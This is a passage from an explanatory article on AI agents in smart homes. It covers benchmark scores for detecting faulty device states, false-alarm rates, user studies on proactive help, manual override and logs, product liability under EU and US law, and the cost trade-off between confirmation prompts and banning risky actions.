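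| Model | Faulty snapshots detected | Normal snapshots flagged | Faulty sequences detected | Normal sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 on sequences, at 67.6%. A program that always raised the alarm would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. Eight of the ten models in the main results scored below that.

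False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where faults are much rarer than in the benchmark. Suppose GPT-5 checks a snapshot every hour and one snapshot in 1,000 shows a real fault. Over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, it would raise 55 false alarms and have a 69% chance of catching the fault. Gemini 3 Pro would raise about seven false alarms a day. To keep false alarms below one a month, a model could flag no more than 0.14% of normal snapshots.

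The models were also poor at identifying the cause. Zou and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the number of devices the model correctly identified by the number that appeared in its answer, the answer key, or both. If the air conditioner and heater are at fault and the model names the heater and the curtain, it scores 1/3. The best average score was 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for sequences. An agent that acted on its own warnings would often switch off the wrong device.

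All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Worked examples in the prompt also raised the average F1 to 80.8% on snapshots and 71.2% on sequences, in tests with 50 cases each. For known dangers, an ordinary program is still the better choice. It can reliably detect a heater and an air conditioner running in the same room once someone has written the rule. The language model could look for unusual situations that no rule covers and report them without acting.

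User studies also support this division. *ProAgent* (2025) tested an assistant that offered help without being asked on 20 people, 90% of whom had never used one. They generally liked it, but the study concluded that an assistant shouldn't offer help just because a relevant object is nearby. Some participants found competing systems less useful because those systems asked whether the user wanted help instead of giving the information. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) found that people often do want an assistant to ask before it acts, though they differ in how much initiative they accept. An agent could therefore say "the back door is open" unasked, but ask before locking it.

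### Override, logs and outages

Wall switches, thermostat dials and door keys should work whatever the agent is doing, and the agent should not reverse a manual change unless someone asks it to. The household also needs one control that stops the agent, cancels its waiting commands and lists the standing rules that are still active.

A readable log would let people find out what happened. An entry might read "22:14, front door unlocked, requested through the kitchen speaker, voice not recognised, code accepted". In the study by He and colleagues, 76.8% of participants, averaged over the six kinds of people, would never let the person delete a lock's log. Only 68.4% would always let a spouse delete it.

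Google keeps device history for up to 60 days, so the record of a door left unlocked in September may be gone by December. Household members can see this history only if an administrator allows it, so a resident without access can't check who opened the door. But full access to door and camera logs lets one resident monitor another. A household could show everyone what the agent did but restrict access to the camera recordings.

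An agent that runs on a company's servers stops working when the internet connection fails. Masood and colleagues designed Trail to run entirely in the home instead. The household must also decide what happens when a sensor stops reporting. Zhan and colleagues' program refuses any request if a required reading is missing. That is a good default for unlocking a door if the residents have keys, but a bad one for turning off an oven.

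### Who is responsible for damage

If an agent unlocks a door and an intruder damages the home, who is liable depends on the country and the cause. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so devices already in people's homes generally fall under older rules that legislators wrote with physical goods in mind.

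Under the new rules, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care, and its terms of use can't exclude that liability. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, though courts can presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A single wrong command may not prove a defect, because the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. Compensation may be lower if the owner was partly at fault, for example by turning off the spoken code. The directive covers damaged property but may not cover stolen items. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which matters to people who build their own agents.

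In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Terms of use for consumer software commonly disclaim warranties and cap what the company will pay. So households can't count on compensation, which is another reason to restrict risky actions in advance.

### What strict limits cost

Strict limits also take up people's time. Suppose a household unlocks its front door once a day, the agent gets 2% of those commands wrong, and each mistake does 720 units of harm. If the household bars the agent from the lock, somebody has to use a key or the lock's own app, which takes 30 seconds, counted as 3 units. A confirmation prompt counts as 0.5 units, as before.

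| Policy | Daily cost if users notice 90% of mistakes | Daily cost if users notice 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock without asking | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Unlock after confirmation | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Never let the agent unlock | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Asking users to confirm an action is better than banning it only if they notice at least 83% of the agent's mistakes. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.5%, they would need to notice only 31%.

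The result also depends on who lives in the home. If a resident needs five minutes to reach the door, a ban means a loss of 30 units a day, and confirmation is better even if that person notices only one mistake in five.
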